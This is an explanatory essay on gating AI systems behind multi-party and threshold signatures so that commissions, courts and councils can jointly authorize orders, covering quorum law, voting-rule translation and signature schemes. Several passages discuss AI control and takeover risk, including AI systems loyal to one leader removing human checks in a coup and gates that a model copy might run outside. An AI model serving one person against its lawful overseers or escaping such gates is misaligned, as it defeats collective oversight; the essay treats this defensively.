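# Threshold and multi-party signatures on orders from courts, commissions and cabinets to AI systems

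## Why an AI system might require an order signed by several officials

A multi-party signature is a cryptographic proof that several people approved the same text. Cryptocurrency custodians use them so that no single employee can move a client's funds. The technique could also serve public bodies whose members hold power jointly, such as a panel of judges, a regulatory commission or a cabinet. If such a body gives work to an AI system, software can block any instruction in the body's name until enough members have signed it. The members can each add an ordinary signature, or any large enough group of them can together produce a single signature, called a threshold signature.

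### Bodies that decide together

A collegial body is a group that holds a legal power jointly, so no member can use it alone. Its rules usually set a quorum and a decision rule. The quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for the body to act. The decision rule is the number or combination of votes needed to carry a decision once there is a quorum.

For example, a commission of five members, A to E, might have the power to order an AI system to suspend payments from an account. Its quorum is three, and it decides by a majority of those voting. If only A, B and C meet and all three vote, A and B can carry the order over C's objection. If all five vote, A and B need a third vote.

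Even lawyers and judges can confuse a majority of those voting with the number of votes a board needs to act. LCW's *Court Reverses Preliminary Injunction After Finding Corporate Board Lacked Required Votes*, a law firm's case note, describes a California company whose board had purportedly approved an assignment. The trial court upheld the approval because a quorum was present and the two directors who voted for it were a majority of those voting. The higher court reversed because the board lacked the required votes.

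### What a digital signature proves

Each signer has two mathematically linked keys, both very large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret, usually in a phone or a small hardware device, while anyone may see the public key. If the scheme is sound, no attacker has enough computing power to work out the private key from the public one.

To sign an order, A's device first computes a hash of the text, a short fingerprint of fixed length. The common function SHA-256 turns a text of any length into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same result. The device then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature:

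signature = Sign(private key, hash of the order)

The recipient hashes the text it received and runs Verify(public key, hash of the order, signature), which returns yes or no. If someone has changed "account 4417" to "account 4471" along the way, the hash differs and the check fails.

A valid signature thus proves that someone able to use A's private key signed exactly this text, but not that A meant to approve it. An aide may have A's phone and passcode, A may have signed without reading, or malicious software may have shown A one text and signed another. The signature also doesn't show whether A still holds office, whether the commission met, or whether the order is lawful. Connecting a key to a person and an office requires a roster, an authenticated list of who may sign for the body.

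*HDP* (2026) is a protocol for recording which human authorized an AI agent's work. Its first version signs every step with the key of the party that issued the authorization, so a signature shows that the issuer recorded the step, but not that the named agent carried it out. The protocol also records what a human authorized without enforcing it. A signature can restrain an AI system only if there is a gate, which is ordinary software outside the AI model that checks signatures and blocks the action if the check fails.

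### The check that an obedient system removes

Institutions have always relied on people to carry out their orders. A clerk enters the judgment, a payments officer releases the money, and either may ask whether the order is genuine. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, treats this dependence as one of the main limits on rulers. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can use their discretion, refuse, or blow the whistle. If AI systems loyal to one leader took over those jobs, this limit would disappear.

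An AI system can end up obeying one person instead of the whole commission, even if nobody built in a loyalty to that person. If the system accepts instructions from any session logged in under the commission's account, then the chair, the chair's assistant or a thief with the password can act as the whole commission.

Something similar has happened with human staff. The Inter-American Foundation is a US agency that funds community projects in Latin America and the Caribbean. By statute, its nine-member board directs all its powers. *Aviel v. Gor* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes how representatives of the Department of Government Efficiency told a Treasury official on 26 February 2025 to cancel all the foundation's contracts. The Treasury office that handled some of the foundation's finances raised concerns about whether this was legal.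 Two days later the White House named Pete Marocco acting chairman. Marocco could not enter the headquarters, so he held an "emergency board meeting" outside, where he was the only purported member present, and voted to make himself the foundation's acting president. He then directed the same Treasury office to end the foundation's grants. This time the office complied, citing the new president's authority, and almost all the grants ended within two days.

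In *Aviel v. Gor*, the court found that Marocco had no power to act for the board because the Senate had never consented to the appointment. The court did not decide whether one person can be a quorum of nine. The government dropped its appeal in September 2025, according to the case summary by Akkerman-Byram (2025).

Human refusal looks fragile in this case, since the same office refused one order and carried out the next, which bore an official title. A payment system that required signatures from a majority of the nine board seats would have stopped the second order, unless whoever kept the roster had changed it first. That exception is serious because the White House maintained that the foundation had no board at the time.

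Marocco also became acting chair of the US African Development Foundation, which has a seven-seat board. A grantee and two employees who sued reported that Marocco cut off staff access to the Treasury's financial systems and the agency's own network, so that nobody else there could officially communicate with the grantee. More than a year after the appointment, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Rural Development Innovations Limited v. Marocco* (2026) that Marocco's acts as board member and president were void. A requirement for several signatures has the advantage of applying before the money stops, whereas a court can only sometimes undo an order afterwards.

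An alternative is to train the AI system itself to recognise illegitimate orders. Forethought recommends something close to this, that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help with coups, but concedes that the right behaviour is hard to specify when rival authorities disagree about what is legal. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* critiques the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. It calls the expected behaviour "extremely unclear" in some edge cases, including when those with authority over Claude hold it illegitimately.

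Ordinary software can count valid signatures against a roster the same way every time, but this is a much narrower check than a payments officer can make. If three members of the commission agree to freeze a political opponent's account, the software will find three valid signatures and accept the order, where the officer might have refused. Joint signatures can replace the part of the human check that guards against one person posing as the whole body. They do not stop a majority from issuing an unlawful order, so a system that relies on them still needs a court, or an AI or human willing to refuse.

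### Proposals for several approvers

Forethought's proposals are most developed for autonomous weapons, and it sketches two ways to keep any one person from controlling too many of them. In the first, different weapons report to different officers, so a general can command a large force only through human subordinates. In the second, a large group of weapons can act as one force, but several people must approve its orders. Larger changes in strategic objectives could require more approvers, and a court could have a chance to veto unlawful orders.

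Forethought applies the same idea in its advice to AI companies. Developers keep versions of their models without the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Forethought suggests that access to these versions could require permission from several parties, and it wants the safeguards to hold against even the most senior executives. It also suggests training AI systems that do AI research to withhold help with research open to misuse until several people sign off, with more signatures required for projects that use a lot of computing power.

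Forethought presents these rules as preliminary, and its main text names no signature scheme for the approvals. Approval by several people is also different from approval by a collegial body. If one president can dismiss all five officials who sign an order, their signatures may reflect only the president's opinion. How much protection the extra approvers add depends on whether they can safely refuse, which cryptography does not affect.

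US military policy has instead emphasized the chain of command. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command. But a chain of command ends in one person, and a machine that follows it perfectly offers no protection against that person. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Oktenli calls for a built-in layer that enforces limits on what autonomous systems may do. Such a layer could require five signatures on an order as easily as one.

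The obvious objection to requiring several signatures is that it delays the order. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a study of security for robots controlled by language models, distinguishes two sources of delay. If a gate checks one ordinary signature per approver, verifying an action that needs *r* approvers takes about *r* times as long as verifying a single signature. Waiting for the supervisors to respond may cause the larger delay. That could rule the method out for a weapon under attack. For the commission, delay can be harmful or useful, because an account holder with a few hours' warning can empty the account, while a hasty suspension can leave a business unable to pay its staff.

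Some commercial designs already include parts of what a commission would need. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a payment arrangement for jobs done by AI agents. When a person hires through an AI assistant, releasing the funds requires two of three signatures, the assistant's and either the person's or that of an underwriter who insures the job. The current version of *HDP* requires humans to sign in sequence, but approval by any M of N humans at once is planned. Everyday tools are further behind. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs AI agents and connects them to outside tools. On their reading of the interfaces, none produces an approval record that a third party can verify. A commission using one of them might well be unable to prove to a court who approved an order.

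### Signing an order and sharing a model

Researchers had considered joint control of AI before Forethought's report, though mostly control of the system itself. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) proposed research on "shareable execution control", in which each stakeholder controls some aspect of how a system runs. Their simplest example is a computer that will not run a program until several users have entered their passwords. They also imagined two institutes trading partial control over each other's technology because each is nervous about the other's risk-taking.

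Critch and Krueger also noted that the rule for stopping a system need not match the rule for starting it. Some systems might shut down only if every overseer agrees, and others when any one of them orders it. Both choices carry risks. Overseers who halt a system too often make it useless, and those who can switch off a system on which society depends can use that power for extortion. Given general worries about cybersecurity, Critch and Krueger doubted that a purely cryptographic mechanism would satisfy everyone, and suggested that stakeholders might want to hold physically separate parts of the system.

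Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, shared control of a neural network by dividing its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, between parties. In their example, Alice runs an input through the first layer, which she holds, and sends the result to Bob, who holds the remaining layers and completes the calculation. Neither can use the model without the other. Encrypted computation can do the same with stronger guarantees, but the researchers put its overhead at more than 24 times for one technique and more than 1,000 times for another, too much for training large networks.

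The weakness of splitting a network between Alice and Bob is that Bob might rebuild Alice's part. Martic and colleagues erased portions of trained networks and measured how much retraining was needed to restore them, as a fraction of the original training. Networks that had learned to play video games by trial and error were harder to restore than image classifiers, and the number of missing parameters mattered less than their type and position. These measurements are upper bounds, since an attacker might find a faster method.

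Sharing a model and jointly signing an order to it solve different problems. If Alice and Bob share a model, both must take part in every computation, so the model stops if Bob falls ill. Members of a commission sign only once per order, a quorum can act without absent members, and the AI system can do other work between orders. However, the signatures protect only what is behind the gate that checks them. An operator with a full copy of the model can run it for other purposes without asking the commission, whereas Alice cannot run the shared model without Bob. This may be tolerable for suspending payments, provided the gate guards the payment system as well as the model, so that a copy running outside the gate cannot access the account.

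### The commission's order

Blocking a bank account is a realistic example of an action that such a gate would control. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing companies' AI systems, lists permanently blocking an account among the actions for which an AI agent should wait for human approval. The commission's order is milder, since it suspends all outgoing payments from account 4417 for fourteen days.

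Before the AI system can act on that sentence, its designer has to decide which combinations of signatures count as a decision, because two votes are enough at one meeting and too few at another. The designer also has to choose between a separate signature from each member and a single joint one. The order must be worded exactly enough for the gate to compare it with what the AI system is about to do. D, who voted against, may want a dissent on the record, while other bodies vote in secret. If C owns shares in the company that holds the account, C has to withdraw from this case but keep the right to sign in the next. Members resign or die while the system is running, and their keys must then stop working without preventing the commission from acting. The design also has to handle B losing a phone, or the chair getting two colleagues to sign something other than what they see on the screen.

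## Translating quorum and voting rules into signature requirements

Two signatures can be enough to bind one five-seat commission but not another, so the designer of a gate has to start from the law that created the body. Some voting rules translate directly into "any k of the n members must sign", but others do not, including that of the example commission, which decides by a majority of those voting.

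### What a quorum is a fraction of

The word "quorum" comes from the commissions that English kings issued to justices of the peace. Two or more justices could decide a felony case, but at least one had to come from a list of named justices, which was introduced by the word *quorum*, Latin for "of whom". A modern quorum is usually a number. Bednar and Phillips (2026), in *Commission Quorums*, compared the rules of 76 US federal commissions and found that vacant seats affect these quorums in different ways. Many seats have fallen vacant since President Trump began removing commissioners in 2025.

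A fixed quorum is a set number or a majority of all seats, including vacant ones. A nine-seat body with a fixed majority quorum needs five members present even if only seven are in office. An appointed-majority quorum is a majority of the members in office, so the same body with five members left needs only three. Some statutes require "a majority" without specifying a majority of what.

Of the 41 commissions whose statutes contain a quorum rule, 28 have a fixed quorum, four have an appointed majority and eight have the unspecified kind. The last is the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), whose five-seat body has a quorum that falls in steps. On a five-seat body, the number of members who must attend is:

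| Members in office | Fixed majority of seats | Majority of those in office | CPSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | cannot act | 2 | 2, for six months only |
| 1 | cannot act | 1 | cannot act |

A designer can write a fixed quorum into the gate once. If the quorum is a majority of appointed members, the gate also needs the number of members in office, and for the CPSC it needs the date on which membership fell to two. Whoever keeps the roster then has some control over the threshold as well as the names, because removing two of five members from the list lowers the quorum from three to two.

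If a quorum is a majority of the members in office, a single remaining member can be a quorum. In 1992 the general counsel of the Railroad Retirement Board concluded that one remaining member could exercise most of the board's functions. A signature requirement based on this rule would then fall to one, and the body would lose the protection of needing several signatures. The Legal Services Corporation avoids this by setting its quorum at a majority of the directors in office, but never fewer than four.

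### When the statute has no quorum rule

The statutes of the other 35 commissions contain no quorum rule, so Bednar and Phillips looked for one in regulations and bylaws. Nine commissions had set the quorum at a majority of members in office, six at a fixed number, six at an unspecified majority and two by a formula with a floor. They found no quorum rule for the remaining twelve, seven of which also had no public voting rule.

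Judges can fall back on the common law, under which a majority of the members is a quorum and a majority of those present decides. Legal reference works disagree about whether vacant seats on a public body count toward the number of members, although company law consistently counts them. The same works mostly hold that a body cannot change the default without explicit authority, but federal appeals courts have been more lenient with agencies. In 1996 one upheld a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that sets the quorum at the number of commissioners in office when there are fewer than three.

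Bednar and Phillips want courts to apply the common-law default strictly and to count vacant seats. They argue that commissions writing their own rules tend to choose ones that keep them running at the expense of deliberation. They accept that some commissions would lose their quorums under this approach.

When a gate's signature threshold is wrong, an error in one direction is usually worse than an error in the other. If the law requires two votes and the gate is set to three signatures, the commission has to find another signer or have a person carry out the order. A gate set to two when the law requires three may let the AI system carry out a void order, and a court may be unable to repair the damage. Where the law is unclear, the higher number is therefore the better default for freezing an account, but it may be the wrong one for recalling dangerous products, where failing to act can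 kill people.

### Two votes out of five

The Supreme Court's *FTC v. Flotill Products* (1967) is the leading decision on how few members can bind a commission. All five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) heard argument in the case against Flotill. Two of them retired before the decision, and a new commissioner declined to take part, having missed the argument. The remaining three agreed that Flotill had granted unlawful promotional allowances but split 2–1 on a second charge, about payments in lieu of brokerage.

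The appeals court enforced the first part of the commission's order but refused to enforce the second, writing that "two of five is too few." The Supreme Court reversed, holding that unless a statute provides otherwise, a simple majority of the members is a quorum and a majority of that quorum can act for the whole body. Flotill's lawyers argued that courts were an exception and that the FTC resembled a court. The justices doubted that the exception existed and found that it would not cover an agency even if it did.

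If each of the three commissioners had signed the parts of the order they supported, the second part would have carried two valid signatures, and a gate requiring three would have blocked an order that the Supreme Court found lawful. The Court rejected the rule that a gate could have enforced just by counting signatures, which required three votes regardless of attendance. The case also shows that the parts of an order may need separate signatures, since members can agree on one part and divide on another.

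In *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a group exercising the National Labor Relations Board's delegated powers must keep at least three members. The board has five seats and a quorum of three. It may delegate its powers to a group of at least three members, and two members are a quorum of such a group. In December 2007 the board had four members and expected to lose two, so it delegated all its powers to a group of three. The delegation took effect on 28 December, and one member's appointment expired on 31 December. The other two decided almost 600 cases over the next 27 months, and the Court held that they had no authority to do so.

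For a few days in December, Liebman and Schaumber could have decided a case together if their colleague had withdrawn from it because of a conflict of interest. In January they could not, even though the same two people could have signed with the same keys. The majority wrote that having enough participants for a quorum "does not necessarily establish that the larger body is properly constituted". A gate for the board would have needed to check both that the group still had three members and that enough of them had signed.

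In federal appeals courts, a panel must start a case with three judges, but two may finish it if the third dies or has to withdraw. The gate for a court panel would therefore have to check the panel's membership on the day the court assigned the case, whereas the gate for the labor board would check membership on the day of the order.

### Authorized sets

Once the law is clear, the designer can list the groups of members whose signatures suffice for an order. Let N be the set of members {A, B, C, D, E}. Each group on the list is a subset of N called an authorized set, and Γ is the collection of all authorized sets. The gate checks each signature it receives, forms the set S of members who validly signed, and accepts the order if S is in Γ.

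Any workable Γ has one property. If S is an authorized set and T contains everyone in S plus some others, then T must be authorized too:

if S ∈ Γ and S ⊆ T, then T ∈ Γ

Mathematicians call such a collection monotone. The gate could not enforce a rule that lacked this property. Suppose that it accepted signatures from A, B and C but rejected signatures from A, B, C and D. Anyone holding all four could leave out D's and submit the other three.

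The simplest monotone rule is k-of-n, which authorizes every set of at least k members:

Γ = {S ⊆ N : |S| ≥ k}

For three of five, Γ has 16 members: ten sets of three, five sets of four, and the whole commission.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which has six seats, has a rule of this kind. Garrett (2025), in *Federal Election Commission*, a report for the US Congress, lists the actions that require at least four votes in favour, including holding hearings, making rules, going to court, issuing advisory opinions and approving enforcement. For these, the gate needs any four of six signatures, regardless of attendance or vacancies. It doesn't need a separate quorum check, because a meeting of three cannot produce four votes.

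For other decisions under the campaign finance law, a majority vote of the members is enough, according to the statutory text in LegalFix's *§ 30106. Federal Election Commission*. The gate would thus have to identify the kind of action an order concerns before checking whether it has enough signatures. The same provision forbids members to delegate their votes, so a commissioner who left a signing device with an aide to use at the aide's discretion would probably violate it.

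A fixed count is easy to check, but it can stop the body from acting. No more than three FEC members may belong to the same party, so four votes always require agreement across party lines or with an independent. The requirement stays at four even when members leave. By early December 2026 the FEC had lacked four members for more than 19 months. *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, a press release from the campaign group Issue One, put the backlog at over 300 enforcement matters. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that a Senate committee had just advanced two nominees.

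Some voting rules can be expressed as authorized sets but not as a k-of-n threshold. When the FEC has fewer than four members, an internal rule still lets it approve basic administrative matters by majority, unless every vote in favour comes from the same party. In the summer of 2025 it had two Democrats, Broussard and Lindenbaum, and one Republican, Trainor. Trainor and either Democrat made an authorized set, as did all three together, but Broussard and Lindenbaum alone did not, though a two-of-three gate would have accepted them. To apply the rule correctly, the gate would need a roster that lists each member's party. The rule is still monotone, since an additional vote in favour can never defeat a motion.

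### Why a majority of those present does not fit

The example commission has a quorum of three, and the number of yes votes it needs depends on how many members vote. Assume for the moment that everyone who attends votes yes or no. No single value of k then fits:

| Members voting | Yes votes needed | Gate with k = 2 | Gate with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no quorum | wrongly accepts 2–0 | correct |
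| 3 | 2 | correct | wrongly blocks 2–1 |
| 4 | 3 | wrongly accepts 2–2 | correct |
| 5 | 3 | wrongly accepts 2–3 | correct |

Each of the five members can vote yes, vote no or stay away, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible patterns. The order lawfully passes in 81 of them. With k = 3, the gate accepts 51 of these and blocks the other 30, all of them 2–1 votes. With k = 2, it accepts all 81 but also 50 patterns in which the order fails: 10 with only two members present, 30 ties and 10 defeats by 2–3. These counts are not probabilities, because members of a real commission attend most meetings and often agree, which makes some patterns more likely than others.

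No choice of authorized sets can fix this, because the same people may have signed in favour whether the order passes or fails. If C attends and votes no while D and E stay away, A and B carry the order, so {A, B} must be in Γ. If D and E also attend and vote no, A and B lose, so {A, B} must not be in Γ.

In many real bodies, the number of votes needed to act depends on how many members attend. Bednar and Phillips found that a majority of those present is the most common voting rule among the 76 commissions they studied, and that 14 combine it with a fixed quorum, the common-law arrangement. One of these is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where two of the five members can act if only three attend.

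The law accepts the risk that two members will act against the wishes of three, because the absent members could have come to the meeting. A signature gate with k = 2 would go much further and let two members override three colleagues who came and voted no.

Abstentions can also affect the result, depending on whether the law requires a majority of members voting or of members present. If A and B vote yes, C votes no and D attends but abstains, the order passes under the first rule, with two of the three votes cast, but fails under the second, because only two of the four members present supported it. The two phrases are easy to confuse, so the designer has to find out which one the law uses.

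### Signed ballots and the missing no votes

One fix is to have every member sign a yes or no ballot on the exact text of the order. The gate accepts the order if it receives at least three valid ballots, with more yes than no. In a lawful 2–1 decision, A and B submit their yes ballots with C's no ballot, and the gate correctly accepts the order.

Now suppose that all five members vote and A and B lose 2–3. They submit their own yes ballots and C's no ballot, but withhold D's and E's. The gate receives three genuine signatures and a 2–1 vote, as it would after a lawful decision, so it accepts an order that the commission rejected.

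The trick works because the rule on ballots is not monotone. Adding D's and E's ballots would turn the result from yes to no, and whoever submits the evidence can always leave ballots out. Let V be all the ballots that members signed. The gate tests only the ballots it receives, so a determined submitter succeeds whenever any subset of V passes. For the example commission, some subset passes whenever V contains at least two yes ballots and at least three ballots in all, so that is the rule the gate really enforces. Compared with counting two signatures, requiring ballots rules out the 10 patterns with only two members present but still lets through the same 30 ties and 10 defeats.

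Stronger cryptography would not help, since every signature in the trick is valid. A missing ballot can mean either that the member was absent or that someone hid a no vote. If the gate treats missing ballots as absences, A and B can cheat. If it treats them as no votes, A and B need a third yes, and the rule becomes three of five again. The gate could require a signed statement from all five members, including "I was absent", but then any member could block every order by not signing.

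To tell absence from opposition, the gate needs a complete and authenticated record of who attended and how they voted. One way to get this is to include the attendance list in every ballot, so that C's ballot would read, "A, B, C, D and E are present, and I vote no." The gate would require at least three ballots with identical lists and would count a missing ballot from anyone on the list as a no vote. A and B could sign new ballots listing only three members, but C's ballot would still list five. They could succeed only if C signed the false list too, and three cooperating members could have passed the order anyway by voting for it.

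The attendance list creates a new problem in the ordinary 2–1 case. If C attends, loses the vote and refuses to sign a ballot, A and B have only two ballots and cannot prove that C was there. A secretary could sign the roll to confirm C's presence, but a dishonest secretary could help A and B fake a quorum. The designer has to either let a member who lost the vote block the order by refusing to sign, or trust one more official.

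Waiting for objections looks simpler, but it would let absent members defeat lawful decisions. The gate would hold each order for a day and let any member submit a no ballot directly, which D and E would have every reason to do. Because the gate couldn't verify attendance, their objections would block the order even if they had stayed at home during a lawful 2–1 decision. The commission would in effect be deciding by a majority of those who respond within a day.

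The alternative is to change the law to require a fixed count of three votes in favour. A commission may not be able to do this by itself. Bednar and Phillips discuss an 1886 case in which Maryland's highest court held that a city council could not raise its own quorum above the common-law majority without authority to do so. The commission might avoid this problem by keeping 2–1 orders lawful but having the AI system act only on three signatures. A payments officer would carry out the 2–1 orders by hand. For a body that rarely meets with only three members, this is probably better than building an attendance system that has to be right every time.

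### Weighted votes in the UN Security Council

Some bodies give certain members more influence than others. A weighted rule assigns each member i a number wᵢ and accepts a set S if the weights of its members reach a threshold q:

Σ wᵢ ≥ q, summed over the members i in S

The UN Security Council has five permanent and ten elected members. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes in favour, including those of all the permanent members. Weights of 7 for each permanent member and 1 for each elected member, with a threshold of 39, reproduce this text exactly:

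- All five permanent members and four elected members reach 5 × 7 + 4 = 39, which passes.
- All five permanent members and three elected members reach 38, which fails.
- Four permanent members and all ten elected members reach 4 × 7 + 10 = 38, which also fails.

The council's practice differs from the text in that a permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. In 2011 the council authorized force in Libya by ten votes to none, with five abstentions, including Russia's and China's. The three permanent and seven elected members in favour had a combined weight of 3 × 7 + 7 = 28, so a gate requiring 39 would have blocked the resolution.

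Lowering the threshold to 28 would admit the Libya vote but abolish the veto, since four permanent members would reach 28 by themselves. No other choice of weights can solve the problem because, as with A and B on the commission, the yes votes alone do not determine the result. If Russia and China had voted no instead of abstaining, the same ten members would have been in favour, but the resolution would have failed.

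The Security Council's rule is easier to repair than the commission's, because the gate has only five possible vetoes to rule out. Each permanent member that abstains could sign a statement that it does not object. The gate would require nine yes votes and, from each permanent member, either a yes or a statement of no objection. Hiding a signature could never help an order pass, so this rule is monotone. The drawback is that a permanent member could block an order by signing nothing, without casting a veto in public.

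### The EU Council's double majority

The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states vote on laws, normally needs 55% of the states, which is 15 of the present 27. Those states must also have at least 65% of the Union's population. A further clause prevents three large states from blocking a law together: opponents with more than 35% of the population still lose unless there are at least four of them. A law therefore passes in either of two ways:

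(at least 15 states and at least 65% of the population) or (at least 24 states)

No single set of weights can express this rule. Suppose one coalition has exactly 15 states, including Malta and Luxembourg but not Germany, and well over 65% of the population. Another has 22 states, including Germany but neither Malta nor Luxembourg, and needs Germany to reach 65%. Both coalitions win. If the first trades Malta and Luxembourg to the second for Germany, both lose, because the first now has only 14 states and the second has 23 states but too few people. With a single set of weights, the trade would leave the coalitions' combined weight unchanged, so if both had reached the threshold before the trade, at least one would still reach it afterwards.

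The rule thus needs several weighted conditions at once. The dimension of a voting rule is the smallest number of weighted conditions that can express it when all of them must hold. Sascha Kurz and Stefan Napel showed in 2016, when the Union had 28 members, that the Council's rule had a dimension of at least seven. The smallest set of conditions they found had 13,368. If the conditions can be joined by "or" as well as "and", three are enough.

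A gate that receives a separate signature from each state can check those three conditions in a few lines of code by counting the states that signed, adding up their populations, and checking whether at least 24 signed. The gate also needs current population figures, which someone has to authenticate. The large dimension would matter only to a designer building the entire rule from weighted thresholds that must all be met.

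The Council's rule counts only votes in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a no, and hiding a state's ballot can never help a law pass. In this respect, the EU's rule is easier to enforce with signatures than the majority vote of a five-member commission, even though it is more complex.

### Urgent orders by one member

A body may want different numbers of signatures for different actions. If the commission learns at midnight that someone is about to empty account 4417, it may be unable to reach three members in time. Many bodies have rules that would let fewer people act. Bednar and Phillips found that 33 of their 76 commissions expressly provide for delegating powers to individual members, staff or others, and 11 have their own regulations for emergencies. The bylaws of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting allow a majority of the surviving directors to act as a quorum after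 a "catastrophe".

These powers vary greatly. Under the FTC's rules, a sole remaining commissioner can exercise the functions that the commission has delegated for periods without a quorum. A sole member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears disputes between federal employees and their agencies, can do little more than help the parties settle. The FEC's statute forbids members to delegate their votes. A designer can therefore add a one-signature emergency mode only if the law governing that body allows it.

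The Supreme Court explained in *Flotill* that a 1961 reorganization plan let the FTC act faster by delegating functions to an individual commissioner. A majority of the commission less one could bring that commissioner's action before the full commission for review. With all five seats filled, one member could act, two could force a review, and the ordinary rule would govern the final decision.

A gate could copy these steps. One authorized member could suspend payments for 24 hours, two could convene the full commission, and the suspension would lapse unless the commission confirmed it. Because the gate cannot determine whether an emergency exists, a single signature should authorize only short, reversible actions. The gate must also reject a second one-day suspension of the same account without a vote, or one member could freeze it indefinitely by signing a new suspension each day.

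### Fewer signatures to stop than to start

The same reasoning suggests letting fewer members halt an AI system than are needed to start it, a possibility Critch and Krueger raised.

The case for requiring few signatures to halt an AI system is strongest when delay is dangerous and a halt is easy to reverse. If the system begins suspending the wrong accounts, two members who notice should not have to wait for a third. A low requirement also helps when the body loses its quorum. Garrett notes that work the FEC has already authorized can continue without a quorum, and courts have allowed labor board staff to keep using powers delegated to them before the board lost its quorum. Similarly, an AI system with a standing order might keep running when too few members remain to stop it under the ordinary rule.

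The main objection is that a minority gains a veto. Suppose that *a* signatures start an action and *s* signatures stop it, on a body of n members. Up to n − *a* members may have opposed the start. If *s* is no larger than that, the members who have just lost the vote can immediately undo it. To prevent this, the two numbers must satisfy:

*a* + *s* > n

On a five-member commission, requiring three signatures to start the system and three to stop it meets the condition, as does requiring four to start and two to stop. Requiring three to start and two to stop does not, because the majority could keep restarting the system and the minority could keep halting it. A low threshold for stopping without a minority veto thus requires a higher threshold for starting, which makes the body more prone to the kind of deadlock seen at the FEC.

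Requiring few signatures for a shutdown also helps attackers, who then need to steal fewer keys or coerce fewer signers. This matters little if the system drafts reports, but stopping one that pays pensions harms people within days.

"Stop" can be ambiguous too. The commission's order tells the AI system to suspend payments, so halting the system could either keep the account frozen or end the suspension and let the money leave. If two members can end the suspension, a pair friendly to the account holder can defeat the order for good. The lower number of signatures should therefore be enough only for the outcome that the commission can reverse later, whichever word the order uses.

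The 1961 plan suggests a compromise in which the minority can force a review but cannot decide its outcome. Two members could pause the system once per order for 48 hours, after which it would resume unless the full commission voted to end the order. This fails if the commission has lost its quorum, because it could not hold the vote and the system would restart without supervision. In that case the pause should last until a quorum returns. A time limit on every order, such as the fourteen days for account 4417, limits the harm if nobody is left who can lawfully pause the system.

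## Choosing a signature scheme and producing the joint signature

After deciding which groups of members may act, the designer chooses how they will sign. A clerk can sign for the whole body after the vote, or each member can sign separately. The signers can also merge their signatures into one multisignature, or the members can share a single private key that none of them holds alone and use it to produce a threshold signature. A body of 3 to 30 members rarely needs a shared key, although cryptographers have put most of their recent effort into them. Separate signatures are simpler and show who approved the order.

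### One office key held by a clerk

In the simplest arrangement, the commission votes without using cryptography and the clerk records the result. If the order passes, the clerk signs it with the commission's only private key. The gate then checks one signature against one public key.

A clerk can apply any voting rule, including a majority of those voting, because the clerk sees who came to the meeting. The public key also stays the same when members change. But the clerk, or anyone who gets hold of the signing key, can sign an order that nobody voted for, and the gate will accept it.

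Software can count the approvals instead of a clerk. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) describes a pattern that firms holding digital assets already use. Each approver signs the transaction with an ordinary key. A rule engine, usually inside a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device that stores keys), counts the approvals and signs with a master key once there is a quorum. This prevents a clerk from inventing a vote, but anyone who breaks into the rule engine can bypass the quorum.

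### A separate signature from each member

With separate signatures, the secretary sends every member the same text and each member's device signs it. Anyone may collect the signatures and pass them to the gate, which ignores duplicates and checks whether the signers form an authorized set.

The signers never have to be online at the same time. A can sign on Monday and C on Wednesday. The gate can identify exactly who signed, and if the voting rule changes, the designer edits the gate's software without changing the keys.

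*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) specifies a gate of this kind for AI agents. All signatures must cover the hash of the same action, and each signer must be on the roster in the right role. Each signature must come from a different person using a different key, so one device enrolled under two names cannot count as two signers. By default, every signature must be timestamped within 15 minutes of the first. That would suit a commission that votes in a meeting but not one that circulates papers for a week. The document is one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not endorsed it.

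Separate signatures take up more space than a joint one, which is the usual argument against them, but the difference is too small to matter for a gate that handles a few orders a day. A signature under the common Ed25519 scheme is 64 bytes long, so thirty need 1,920 bytes. Quantum-resistant signatures are larger, at 2,420 bytes each for the smallest version of the ML-DSA standard, but thirty would still take up only about 73 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. Size does matter on a blockchain, where thousands of computers store every signature indefinitely.

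### Merging signatures with MuSig2 or BLS

MuSig2 and most threshold schemes build on the Schnorr signature, which uses points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add these points together or multiply them by a number, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse the multiplication. Let G be a fixed public point. If the private key is the number s, the public key is P = sG. To sign an order m, the device picks a random number r, called a nonce, which it must never use again. It then computes:

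R = rG

c = H(R, P, m)

z = r + c·s

H is a hash function, and the arithmetic on numbers is modulo a large prime, about 2²⁵² for Ed25519. The signature is the pair (R, z). The gate recomputes c and checks that zG = R + cP, which holds because (r + c·s)G = rG + c(sG). Since z is a sum, several people can each compute a part of it and add the parts.

Adding up the members' public keys to get a group key is unsafe. Suppose A and B have announced the keys P₁ and P₂. C, whose real key is P₃, could announce P₃ − P₁ − P₂ instead. The three announced keys would then add up to P₃, and C could sign for the whole group alone.

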